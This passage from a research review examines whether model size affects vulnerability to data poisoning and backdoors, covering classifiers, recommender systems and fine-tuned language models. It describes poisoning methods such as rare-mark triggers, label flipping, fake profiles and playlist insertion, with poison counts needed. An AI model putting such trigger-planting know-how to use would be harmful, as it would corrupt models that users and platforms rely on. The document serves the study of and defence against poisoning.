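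*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) gives some indirect support to the last row of the table. It compares how fast language models of different sizes memorise new material and how fast they extend it to related categories. With the same amount of data, larger models memorised faster but extended the material more slowly. If the same holds for poisoned labels, a large model could fit them sooner while its predictions for the rest of the group suffer less, at least early in training. However, the tests involved correct inferences about categories and no poisoning.

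A model has less opportunity to isolate the damage from backdoors than from scattered wrong labels. No clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, and the simple rule "trigger means target label" fits every poisoned example. A model that learns general patterns will learn that rule as readily as one that memorises. Even if spare capacity protected large models against scattered wrong labels, that would not mean they resist backdoors.

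## Experiments on text, image and tabular classifiers

Theory does not settle whether extra capacity confines the harm from wrong labels to the mislabelled examples or spreads it through the group they belong to. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 1,626 training runs on three kinds of data. In other experiments on classifiers, a group of people needed to change far fewer examples to influence the model when they planted a mark that hardly anybody else used.

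### Wrong labels for one group at a time

Earlier work had found that some groups are much easier to damage than others. Jagielski and colleagues defined groups in two ways, by annotations in the data and by clustering examples that a trained model represents similarly. According to Gupta and colleagues, attacks on clusters did more damage, but that study did not examine the influence of model size. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found no correlation between a group's size and its susceptibility in linear support vector machines, which separate two categories with a straight boundary. Because all their models were linear, they could not test the effect of capacity either.

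Gupta and colleagues began with a toy example in which points on a plane form 25 clusters and an attacker mislabels most of the points in one cluster. Logistic regression kept almost the same boundary, while a two-layer network with 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster. The example shows the proposed mechanism in its simplest form, on data made to fall into neat clusters.

The main experiments used annotated groups, on the grounds that a real attacker would care about categories that mean something to people. The attacker knows which group to target but cannot see the model's parameters or the test data. In the table below, BERT and its relatives are pretrained language models, and ResNets are image networks.

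| | Adult | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Demographic records | Internet comments | Photographs of celebrities |
| Training examples | 32,561 | 269,037 | 162,770 |
| What the model predicts | Income above $50,000 | Toxic or not | Male or female |
| Models | Logistic regression, small networks | BERT Tiny, Small and Medium; DistilBERT | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101 |
| What defines a group | Ethnicity, gender, education | Toxicity and theme | Hair colour, age, skin tone, beard, build |
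| Number of groups | 63 | 32 | 9 |
| Excess damage at α = 1 | 82% | 27% | 0% |
| Excess damage at α = 2 | 89% | 45% | 22% |

α is again the ratio of wrong to right labels within the group. The excess is how much more target damage the largest model had than the smallest, averaged over groups. These figures are presumably relative differences, because if they were percentage points, the largest Adult model would have lost at least 89 points of accuracy in the average group. A relative excess of 45% means a loss of, say, 29 points instead of 20.

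Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy after poisoning, since the larger models may have started with higher accuracy. At α = 2, DistilBERT, the largest text model, was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 groups of comments, and the largest image model was less accurate than the smallest on six of eight groups of faces. A higher starting point therefore does not fully explain the results. But the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. If size made no difference and the groups were independent, 21 or more out of 32 would occur about once in 18 tries, and six or more out of eight about once in seven.

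There are 256 possible combinations of group, model and poisoning strength for the comments, and 81 for the faces, which include an extra strength (α = 4). Unless the experimenters repeated those runs several times, most of the 1,626 runs come from Adult, which has the simplest models and the largest excess. Part of that excess may come from the step between a linear model and any network at all. Logistic regression adds up separate contributions from ethnicity, gender and education. To misclassify only women of one ethnicity with one level of education, it would have to shift its predictions for many other people who share one of those traits. A small network can represent the combination directly. If the smallest Adult model in the comparison was the logistic regression, the 82% and 89% are weak evidence about what happens when a network that can already represent such combinations gets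 bigger.

The text models also differ in more than size. The three BERT models come from one project and DistilBERT from another, which trained it to imitate a larger BERT. A comparison of the smallest and largest text models therefore also reflects a difference in pretraining.

### Why the size effect appears in the middle

The averages don't show how strongly the results depended on group size. In the smallest groups, poisoning did little to any model, with average damage of 4 percentage points for comments and 9 for faces even with heavy poisoning. In the largest groups, every model failed to a similar degree, with a difference at α = 2 of only 2 points between text models and 1 point between image models. The models differed most in medium-sized groups. The clearest case is the group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, where BERT Tiny lost 2% of its accuracy and BERT Medium lost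 82%.

At α = 2 the attacker labels two thirds of these comments, about 209, as toxic and leaves the other 105 unchanged. The training set also contains 40 comments about Buddhists that really are toxic, so the attack raises the share of comments on this theme labelled "toxic" from 11% to 70%. A model that treats any mention of Buddhists as a sign of toxicity now fits most of the training labels on the subject. BERT Medium learned this pattern better than BERT Tiny, which classified these comments much as before.

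Even in this example, damage does not keep rising with model size across the whole range. The widest gap between any two models on this group was 80 points, between BERT Tiny and BERT Medium. DistilBERT is larger than BERT Medium but cannot have lost noticeably more, or its gap with BERT Tiny would have been wider. The four models lost an average of 48%, so DistilBERT and BERT Small lost an average of about 54%.

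Because α fixes the share of wrong labels, their number grows with the group. An attack at α = 2 flips about 25 labels in a group of 37, 209 in the group of 314, and 3,694 in a group of 5,541. What looks like an effect of group size may largely be an effect of the poison count. An invented curve shows how this could produce the pattern. Let m be the number of wrong labels and c the number at which half the group goes wrong:

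damage = 1/(1 + (c/m)³)

| Wrong labels (m) | Small model, c = 760 | Large model, c = 125 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| 209 | 2% | 82% | 80 points |
| 3,694 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

The values of c are chosen to reproduce the two measured losses on the group of 314, and the exponent is arbitrary. Real models also depart from the curve, since the group of 5,541 lost 79% on average. But the curve shows that a large model could need only a sixth as many wrong labels as a small one, and that an experiment would still find almost no difference if it used too few or too many. The average excess therefore depends on how many groups fall in the range where the models differ, and a data set with more such groups would have given a larger figure with the same models.

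Some results fit this account less well. On toxic comments about Black people, a group of 3,111, the models differed by up to 22 points, but they hardly differed on other groups of similar size. In the photographs, mid-sized groups again showed more variation between models, but the order by size was less clear. There were few such groups, and groups with as few as ten test images were included. In a group that small, one photograph changes the accuracy by ten points.

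The resistance of small groups may have other causes. Five of the seven smallest groups of comments in the analysis consist of toxic comments. Toxic comments are the minority on every theme in the data, so even a clean model may mislabel many of them as harmless, which leaves little accuracy to lose. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models do not extend the wrong label across a small annotated group, which the models may not treat as a unit. A low count can still be enough, however, since Jagielski and colleagues needed only 12 added examples for one of their groups of faces.

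How easily a group can be identified from the data seems to matter at least as much as the size of the model. When a group made up 3% of the training data, the largest model trained on Adult lost up to 80% of its accuracy, compared with around 35% for comments and 25% for faces. Adult has columns for ethnicity, gender and education, and a few words are enough to identify a comment's theme, but an image model has to infer hair colour or age from the pixels. Gupta and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and the data sets differ in many other ways.

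These results support Karan and colleagues' claim about small amounts of data only for attackers who control most of the examples about a small topic. Every attack in the study flipped at least half of a group's labels. The effect of model size was weaker at α = 1 than at α = 2 on all three data sets, and at α = 1 it disappeared on the photographs. The experiments did not test whether larger models are also easier to influence when 5% of a group's labels are wrong.

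### A mark in a résumé

In 2023, Hardt and colleagues tested an attack that targeted résumés containing a planted symbol rather than an existing group. They fine-tuned DistilBERT more than 2,000 times on 25,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and tested it on another 4,783. The model assigned each résumé up to ten IT skills, with about 97% accuracy on unaltered data. In the attack, a random fraction of the freelancers added an otherwise unused formatting symbol to their text and changed their label to a target skill. The experimenters then put the symbol into every test résumé and counted how often the model's top prediction was the target skill.

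The group succeeded consistently with well below 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. The density of the symbol in the text made little difference. The paper's theory predicts this behaviour for a rare signal. The results for wrong labels were very different: DistilBERT was one of the text models that hardly reacted to a few dozen wrong labels in a small group of comments. The comments data set is about ten times as large, which may account for some of the difference, but the same network can evidently be hard to change in one way and very easy to change in another.

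When members could not change their labels, about 10% of the people who already had the target skill had to take part, or roughly 275 résumés for database administrators, 575 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. The model then reliably included the target among its predicted skills but did not reliably rank it first. The experimenters suspected that the rest of the text gave too much evidence for other skills. When they replaced a fraction of the training labels with random ones, keeping the model the same size, the group's success at controlling the top prediction rose sharply.

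Hardt and colleagues used a single architecture, so their experiments cannot show an effect of model size. Because both strategies worked better after more passes through the data, comparing model sizes with this method would also require accounting for how fast each model learns.

### When two groups act at once

Karan and colleagues extended this set-up in 2025 to two groups acting at the same time. They again used DistilBERT, this time trained on 20,000 résumés to assign each résumé to one of ten jobs. Each group had its own target job and inserted a character into its members' résumés. A group acting alone could reach nearly 100% success, but with a second group present, success fell to nearly 25% in the worst case.

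The outcome depended on which characters and targets the groups chose.

- Two groups that used different characters for the same target did each other no noticeable harm.
- Two groups that used the same character for different targets both lost some of their success.
- With different characters and different targets, the result went either way. When both characters occasionally occurred in ordinary résumés, a second group could even help at low participation. When neither character occurred anywhere else, the groups got in each other's way.

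The interference in the last case occurred because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the network processes it, converted both unfamiliar characters into the same token. The groups thought they were using two different marks, but the network received a single mark with two contradictory labels. Adding parameters would not help, because the distinction is lost before the text reaches the network.

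This fits the theory of rare signals, because a second group using the same token supplies contrary evidence that a rare token would not otherwise face. If the token were the only evidence, an optimal classifier would predict the larger group's target job. But in the experiment, one group needed nearly twice as many members as its rival to succeed. The rest of the résumé text, or the frequency of the target jobs, may have favoured the rival. A third group made little difference when all three had the same target job. When it shared a target with only one of the other two, it strengthened that group and weakened the other.

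A group's success in influencing a model depends partly on whether other groups are trying to influence it too. A classifier that a hundred coordinated users can steer on their own may be hard to steer in practice if several groups try at once with marks that the classifier cannot distinguish.

### A linear model beside a language model

Karan and colleagues write in their summary that collective action becomes more effective as models become more complex. Their evidence is a comparison with logistic regression on the Adult dataset. One group wanted craft and repair workers to be classified as high-income, and another wanted managers to be classified as low-income. Each occupation made up about 12–13% of the data.

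The effects were small. Even when everyone in craft and repair took part, the share classified as high earners rose from about 10% to at most 15%. For managers, the share started at 80% and passed 95% only when most of the occupation took part. Two groups acting at the same time also interfered with each other much less than in the résumé experiments.

Complexity is only one of the things that changed between the two experiments:

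| | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Demographic records | Résumés |
| Task | High or low income | One of ten jobs |
| Starting point | No pretraining | Pretrained on general text |
| What members changed | Labels only | Text and labels |
| Where success counts | Everyone in the occupation | Any résumé with the mark |

The most serious difference is in what members changed. The résumé groups added a rare signal, whereas the occupational groups had to overturn a pattern in existing data, and when only some members took part, their colleagues' unchanged labels contradicted theirs. The theory of Hardt and colleagues predicts a large gap between these two tasks even for the same classifier.

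The linear result is also odd. At full participation, every craft and repair worker in the training data was labeled "high income", yet the model gave that label to at most 15% of such workers in the test data. A logistic regression with a separate input for each occupation could easily fit this pattern by giving one input a large weight, and no training example would contradict that. Limited capacity is therefore a poor explanation. The result would make more sense if occupation was encoded as a single number, so that a change for one occupation shifts all the others, or if a strong penalty kept the weights small. Either would be a feature of the set-up, not of linear models in general.

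A fairer test would plant the same rare mark in both models' training data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) comes closer, with three classifiers and two data sets. Backdoor success was extremely high in every case, often at or near 100%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to normal. The paper also reports that an attack's impact depends on the model family and the data as well as the poison rate. The backdoor result is hard to reconcile with the idea that simple models generally barely react. Complexity could still matter, however, because once all the models have reached the maximum success rate, we can't tell which needed fewer examples to get there.

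Feature learning gives a theoretical reason to expect a gap between linear models and networks. In some models, training only adjusts how much weight to give to fixed measurements of the input, while in most modern networks it also changes the measurements. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes how this affects a backdoor. In its model, the clean data form two clusters, and an attacker adds a trigger of strength s to a share π of the examples in one cluster and changes their labels.

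With fixed features, training tilts the decision boundary towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πs. A test input with the trigger lies a distance s further in that direction, so the total push towards the wrong label is proportional to πs². A model that learns features can develop a detector that responds to the square of the trigger's strength, which makes the push proportional to πs⁴. For the same success with fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must get stronger at different rates:

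fixed features: s ∝ π^(−1/2)

learned features: s ∝ π^(−1/4)

An attacker who can poison only a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong if the model's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its features. The attacker's highest possible success rate is the same in both cases. Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network both ways on artificial data and on three standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and found that feature learning lowered the trigger strength needed at every poison rate.

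This gives Karan and colleagues' conclusion some support, since logistic regression has fixed features and DistilBERT does not. But the comparison is between two ways of learning, and networks that differ in this way can have the same number of parameters. In some theoretical set-ups, extremely wide networks barely change their features during training, which would group them with the linear model. If two networks both learn features, the result gives no reason to expect the larger one to need a weaker trigger or less poison.

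### Varying model size and data size separately

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) predates all of these experiments on complexity and is a cleaner test of size. It varied the size of the model and the amount of clean data separately, which corresponds to comparisons A and B. The experiments used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings, or lists of numbers. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the written description, out of several, with the most similar embedding. The trigger was a small patch on the picture, and the poisoned examples paired patched pictures with captions for the attacker's chosen category.

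When 300 of three million pictures (0.01%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Measuring this rate precisely took nearly 10,000 hours of computing, so for comparisons of size the researchers used the backdoor z-score, which needs less computing. It measures how much more alike the embeddings of pictures with the patch are than those of ordinary pictures, relative to the normal variation. In one poisoned model, two ordinary pictures typically had a similarity of about 0.1, and two with the patch had 0.78, a difference of roughly five standard deviations. The researchers trained eight models for each setting.

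For comparison A, they shrank the model and kept the data the same. The model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. The model with five million sometimes did, and its scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4. With 30 million, the score was always between 5.1 and 5.9. When the five-million-parameter model learned the backdoor, the effect was about as strong as in the largest model, so greater size mainly increased the chance that the model learned the backdoor at all.

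That is probably the clearest evidence for the claim among these classifier experiments, because the data and the poison stayed the same and the poison was a very small share overall. But the larger models were also more accurate, so the experiment does not separate model size from general capability. A one-million-parameter network may be too weak to learn much from pictures and captions, poisoned or not. The attack also already succeeded every time at 30 million parameters, so the results do not show whether a model with 300 million would need fewer poisoned pictures.

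For comparison B, Carlini and Terzis kept the poison count at 300 and varied the training set from 50,000 to three million pictures. The poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the score stayed almost constant. One likely reason is the training schedule. They trained for 30 passes through the data, so the model processed each poisoned picture 30 times regardless of the training set's size. Extra clean data added updates between those from the poison but didn't reduce the number of poison updates. Souly and colleagues later found that dilution also made little difference in language models.

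Dilution did matter when the poison count was lower. With 75 poisoned pictures, the score stayed high up to a million training pictures, then fell at two and three million. A related test, which tried to make the model misclassify one particular picture, also suggests some effect. Three poisoned examples among three million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million from another collection succeeded 20% of the time. Five times as many poisoned examples thus had half the success rate, although Carlini and Terzis describe the larger collection as not much harder to poison. The two collections contain different pictures, so size may not be the only cause.

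With 300 poisoned pictures, the amount of clean data made no difference, but with 75, a large enough training set offered some protection. Any experiment of this kind that tests only one poison count could therefore lead to a conclusion that doesn't hold at other counts.

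## Experiments on recommender systems

A recommender learns from records of what its users do, and on most platforms anyone can open an account and add to those records. Experiments show that very few users can steer a recommender, but the result depends heavily on where they put their data. The experiments provide very little evidence about how the recommender's size affects the result.

### Where a few users' data enter

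Matrix factorisation gives every user i a short list of numbers uᵢ and every film or product j a list vⱼ of the same length. The predicted rating is the product uᵢ · vⱼ, which is high when the two lists point in a similar direction. Training looks for the lists that come closest to the known ratings rᵢⱼ, with a penalty λ on large values. If the user lists stay fixed, the best list for an item is

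vⱼ = (λI + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ rᵢⱼuᵢ

where both sums run over the users who rated the item and I is the identity matrix. A fake account that rates the item adds one term to each sum.

Suppose each list has two numbers, (1, 0) for horror fans and (0, 1) for romance fans. Ratings are measured in stars above or below average, and λ = 1. A film's horror number is then the sum of its ratings from horror fans, divided by one more than the count of those ratings. If four horror fans rated the film one star below average, its horror number is −0.8. Twenty fake accounts that look like horror fans and rate the film two stars above average raise the number to 1.44, so the film now counts as a good match for horror fans. If 400 real horror fans had given the same low rating, the twenty fakes would have moved the number only from −1.00 to −0.86. In both cases, even a thousand ratings from romance fans would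 not change the horror number.

*Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) also concludes that, in general, an item is safe only if many real users from the targeted group have rated it, regardless of how many other users have. The twenty accounts have an effect because they are most of the horror fans who rated this film, even though they may be a tiny share of the platform's users.

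However, an item that is easy to move is not always easy to promote. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) found that fake users pulled the target items towards normal users, but that the attack worked less well for unpopular items. The paper suggests that unpopular items start farther away, so they can move a long way without reaching the top of any user's recommendations.

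A sequence recommender also uses the order of events. In the transformer-based kind that many music platforms now use, the model turns each song s into a list of numbers h_s and combines the songs of a playlist p, in order, into a list h_p. It then recommends the K songs for which the product of h_s and h_p is largest. To train it, the developer repeatedly cuts playlists in two and adjusts the parameters so that songs from the second part score highly after the first. One user's playlist is therefore evidence about which songs follow a particular run of songs, and if few other playlists contain a similar run, there is little other evidence to outweigh it. A few more examples may also be enough to move a song from place K + 1, where it is never recommended, into the top K.

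### Fake ratings

The oldest way to exploit a recommender system's training data is the shilling attack, in which an attacker registers many fake accounts and submits forged ratings to bias the training (*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, 2025). The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) credits Lam and Riedl (2004) with two of the simplest versions, the random attack and the average attack. In both, the fake accounts give the promoted product a top rating and rate other products so that they look like ordinary users. The attacker needs to know very little about the real ratings.

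Attacks this simple tend to fail when very few of the accounts are fake. In *IndirectAD* (2025), plain injection of fake profiles at a poison rate of 0.05% never got the target item into any user's top 20 on an Amazon book data set. A more elaborate attack did better in almost every test at low rates. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that, with 1% fake users, its attack achieved a hit ratio (the share of users who get the item in their list) about six times that of the best earlier attack on one film data set. The absolute effect can still be small. In some of that paper's tests, even the stronger attack put the item into the top 20 of well under 1% of users.

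According to *Stability of matrix factorization for collaborative filtering* (2012), Mobasher and colleagues found in 2006 that matrix factorisation resisted fake profiles better than the earlier and simpler nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the tastes of the most similar users. At first sight, this is evidence against the idea that more complex models are generally easier to influence. Cheng and Hurley objected in 2010 that the usual attacks had been effective against nearest-neighbour methods and did not exploit the weaknesses of factorisation. The 2012 paper's own analysis supports both claims, since it shows that factorisation withstands a class of common attacks but not attacks in general. A comparison of two models under one attack may therefore mostly measure how well the attack suits each model.

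Later comparisons also show no consistent relation between a recommender's complexity and how easily fake data influences it. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) used fake ratings to push films down. As the attack grew, predictions got worse for both NeuMF, a neural recommender, and SI, a non-neural method. The predictions of a third method, RDMC, which completes the table of ratings without a neural network, hardly changed. In *IndirectAD*, fake profiles designed against a matrix factorisation model also worked on two neural recommenders, with no significant loss of effect. None of these experiments compares a small and a large version of the same recommender.

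### Fans who place one song

Users can influence a recommender without creating fake accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who try to get a recommender to suggest a new song to people outside their group. Each fan controls one existing playlist and may add the song only once, so that the playlist stays pleasant to listen to.

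The experiment used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to all its users. The data were a million playlists, averaging 66 tracks each, that Spotify users in the United States made between 2010 and 2017. Nearly half of the tracks appear only once in the collection. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner held out 10,000 playlists for testing and another 10,000 for validation. They formed groups ranging from 10 playlists to 20,000 by drawing at random from all except the test playlists, and trained every configuration five times with different random draws.

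Their main measure is amplification. If α is the group's share of the playlists and S(α) is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, then

Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0))/α

The song is new, so S(0) is zero. An amplification of 1 means the model recommends the song as often as it occurs in the training data. Suppose 200 of a million training playlists (0.02%) contain it. If the model recommends it for 46 of 10,000 test playlists (0.46%), the amplification is 23.

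Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compared two ways for fans to choose where to put a song in their playlists. The first puts it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists show what should follow that rare song, so a single insertion may outweigh them. The second puts it before songs that are popular within the group, which concentrates the fans' effort on many similar stretches of music. The first method worked better for tiny groups, and the second for groups above roughly 0.1%, which had enough playlists to compete with the existing pattern. These results fit the theory of planted signals.

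The table gives average results for both. The last column follows from the definition of amplification.

| Group's share | Playlists | Position of the song | Amplification | Recommendations per 10,000 test playlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 200 | After a rare song | 22.8 | 46 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | After a rare song | 16.4 | 164 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | After a rare song | 10.7 | 215 |
| 2% | 20,000 | Before a popular song | about 10 | about 2,000 |

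Larger groups got more recommendations in total but fewer for each playlist in the group. The best result was an amplification of about 25, which was 40 times what an average song achieved with the same number of occurrences. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner mention this peak both for a group of 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the data, and for a share of 0.025%, or about 250 playlists. For the group of 60, an amplification of 25 means about 15 recommendations per 10,000 test playlists, where an average song with 60 occurrences would get fewer than one. The factor of 40 is large partly because the model almost never recommends ordinary songs that rare, but the extra recommendations could still matter a great deal to an unknown musician.

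The effect depended almost entirely on the song's position. With 200 playlists, inserting the song at a random position had no effect, and neither did inserting it at the same position in every playlist. With 1,000 playlists, random insertion reached an average amplification of 3.4, but results varied widely between runs.

To find the rare songs, the fans need to know how common each song is across the whole platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner approximated this with public stream counts from 2024, at least seven years newer than the playlists. With these counts, a group of 1% still achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect knowledge, and a group of 0.1% achieved about half.

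Other artists each lost very little. Every recommendation of the new song displaced another song, but the losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity, and no single song lost nearly as much as the new one gained. Even for large groups, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced one that suited the listener. Members of the group got recommendations of about the same quality as before. A platform that monitors only overall accuracy would therefore have little chance of noticing the group's influence.

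Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also varied some settings of the model for a group of 0.1%. These results bear on capacity, though not on size:

| Change to the model or its training | Amplification (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.4 (7.4) |
| Learning rate halved | 21.8 (1.7) |
| More dropout | 16.1 (10.1) |
| Stronger weight decay | 26.3 (4.4) |
| All three, and half as many attention heads | 27.9 (5.5) |

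Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay both discourage a model from fitting individual examples. If the fans' influence depended on memorisation, increasing either should have reduced it. Their influence stayed level or rose, though with five runs per setting and such large deviations, the rise may be partly chance. Halving the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate songs to one another, usually leaves the number of parameters the same.

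The length of training had a clearer effect. Amplification was practically zero after one pass through the data, 8 after two, and 26 after twelve. It was 16 after the full eighteen passes, but again with a large spread. The fans' method relies on the model having learned which songs tend to follow which, and a barely trained model hasn't yet learned those patterns.

### Film raters who help or hinder each other

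Karan and colleagues studied groups who change their ratings in a matrix-factorisation recommender. They used MovieLens 100k, which contains 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 people tried to raise or lower the rank of ten films. The smallest group was about 1% of the users, more than 150 times the share that the 60 playlists made up of their data.

Karan and colleagues sorted the users into ten clusters by taste and gave each group a home cluster. They drew each member from that cluster with probability p and otherwise from the rest. At p = 1 all the members had similar tastes, and at p = 0.1 they were a random mixture. Each group changed its ratings of the ten films that its members together rated highest. Promoters gave all ten films five stars, and demoters gave them one. They measured success as the hit ratio for the top ten after the change divided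 by the hit ratio before, and ran each combination 100 times.

The size of the group mattered most. Similarity among members made little difference to promoters and a moderate difference to demoters, who generally did better when their tastes were somewhat mixed. This may be because a film's list of numbers changes mainly in directions that reflect its raters' tastes. If all the demoters have similar tastes, they may make the film they rate less appealing to people like themselves without changing its appeal to others.

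Demoting a film was easier than promoting one. Karan and colleagues point out that a film can drop out of a top ten much more easily than it can enter one, because so many other films compete for the places. The choice of films may also have contributed, since the members acted on films they already liked. A promoter often raised a rating from four stars to five, while a demoter lowered it from four or five to one.

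For two groups acting at once, the experiment used a score that compares group 1's result with and without group 2:

score = (hit ratio with both groups / original hit ratio) − (hit ratio with group 1 alone / original hit ratio)

If a group of promoters raises its films to 1.5 times their original hit ratio when acting alone, but only to 1.3 times when the other group is active, its score is −0.2. Two groups of demoters strengthened each other. So did two groups of promoters, which is slightly surprising because they had only ten places to share. Perhaps their lists of favourites partly overlapped. A group of promoters and a group of demoters hindered each other, even though the experimenters had chosen home clusters as far apart in taste as possible. The groups interfered through the user and film lists, which training adjusts to fit all users' ratings at once. In the experimenters' résumé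 experiment with DistilBERT, one cause of interference was that the network could not distinguish the groups' marks.

### Recommenders built on language models

These two studies do not establish that a transformer is easier to steer than a simple factorisation, because they also differ in data, strategy and measure of success. Neither study varies the size of its recommender. The fans introduced a new song at well-chosen positions, while the film raters changed their scores for established favourites. In the song experiment, changing only the positions moved the amplification from zero to 23, so a difference in strategy could easily account for the whole gap between the two studies.

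No published experiment seems to train one recommender at several sizes on the same poisoned data, whether by lengthening the lists of numbers, adding layers or using a larger language model. In the closest test, *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked recommenders that represent each product by a short code and generate the next product's code token by token, as a language model generates text. The fake histories contained a popular product, the trigger, followed by the product to promote. The attack succeeds if the recommender then suggests the promoted product to real users who have just looked at the trigger.

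The trigger was essential. On one Amazon dataset, with 1% fake histories, those without the trigger raised how often the target appeared in the top ten by 0.1 percentage points, while those with it raised this by 43.3 points. With Zhang and colleagues' own method, which also chooses the products that come before the trigger, the increase was 52.4 points.

They repeated one test, on a short-video dataset with 0.5% fake histories, using two language models as the base of the recommender. The figures are again percentage-point increases for the top ten.

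| How the attack chose the items before the trigger | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Very popular items | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Items that often occur with the target | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| By an earlier optimisation method | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| By *AlignPoison* | 18.7 | 23.2 |

All four older attacks did slightly better on the smaller model, and *AlignPoison* did better on the larger one. Testing only one of these attacks could therefore have suggested a trend with size in either direction. The models also come from different companies, had different pretraining, and differ in size by only a factor of 1.5. Some of the gaps may be noise. On the same videos, doubling the share of fake histories lowered the result for random items from 11.3 to 9.8 points, whereas on the Amazon data the result rose from 19.9 to 43.3.

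Backdoors that use an unusual mark as the trigger succeed much more reliably. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) put such a mark into the titles of some products and added fake users who chose them. The recommender, LLaRA, picks one product from a list of candidates. When 1% of the examples were poisoned, it picked the product with the trigger in 96–100% of tests on three data sets. Its accuracy on normal requests rose slightly in most cases. The trigger, rather than the model, probably explains the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. Real users' histories contain many popular products followed by all sorts of things, but almost no real titles contain the mark.

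Ning and colleagues also attacked TALLRec, which learns from only 16 examples, by poisoning one of them. That is the smallest number they could poison, but it is about 6% of the training set. The attack worked again. They did not vary the size of either system.

The content of the fake histories matters for these recommenders, as it did for older ones. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) combined edits to product descriptions with several kinds of poisoning. The edits alone were the least effective. Adding generic fake histories improved the results, and adding histories designed with the help of a stand-in model improved them most on all three data sets.

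### How the number of dimensions could matter

There is at least one theoretical reason to expect model size to matter in matrix factorisation. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in its data. In an invented example, 1,000 mainstream readers have each read the same ten bestsellers, and 100 other readers have each read the same ten niche books. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of readers times the number of books, or 100 for the bestsellers and about 32 for the niche books. A model with one number for each reader and one for each book keeps only the bestseller pattern, so it can't make useful predictions for the niche readers and will probably recommend bestsellers to them too. A model with two numbers for each can keep both patterns.

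Fedorova and colleagues ask what happens when mainstream readers deliberately show interest in a niche book. If they show enough interest, the niche pattern crosses the threshold and niche readers get better recommendations, but if they show too much, the recommender misclassifies them as niche readers. In their model the threshold represents how little the platform has learned about its users, but a limit on the number of dimensions would have a similar effect. A small group whose data don't affect a small factorisation might therefore affect a larger one, as the claim about complexity predicts. Extra dimensions could also have the opposite effect, because a model with spare dimensions can represent an odd group of users separately and leave everyone else's recommendations unchanged.

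Their experiment does not test this. They trained a recommender based on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on data from the book site Goodreads, once with the data unchanged and three times with simulated collective action. In the simulations, 80% of the readers mainly interested in the 30 most popular books took part. Each added one of ten niche books to their shelf, along with one, three or seven interactions with older books by the chosen authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the model was the same size throughout, and 80% of the mainstream readers is not a small amount of data.

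## Fine-tuning experiments on language models of different sizes

For language models, unlike for recommenders, researchers have tested the effect of size directly several times since 2023, usually by fine-tuning. They train pretrained models of different sizes on the same few thousand examples and compare how much the poisoned examples change each model's behavior. This is comparison A, at least for the fine-tuning stage. In most of these experiments the larger models changed more, but there are clear exceptions, and part of the difference probably comes from how the experimenters trained and scored the models.

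### Early results that pointed both ways

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a language model trained to follow written instructions. They fine-tuned each size on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, which required the model to judge texts as positive or negative, or as toxic or harmless. About 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the total, linked a chosen name with positive labels. They then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen other datasets and counted how often the model judged them positive.

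The models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters got nearly all of these texts wrong. Both were so close to the maximum error rate that this test can't show a difference between them. Wan and colleagues say only that the smallest model, with 770 million parameters, had less than half the error rate of the 3-billion model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest model's error rate as 40%. A weaker attack, in which all the poisoned examples had correct labels, stayed well below the maximum. It reached an error rate of 55.6%, but only 24.8% on the smallest model.

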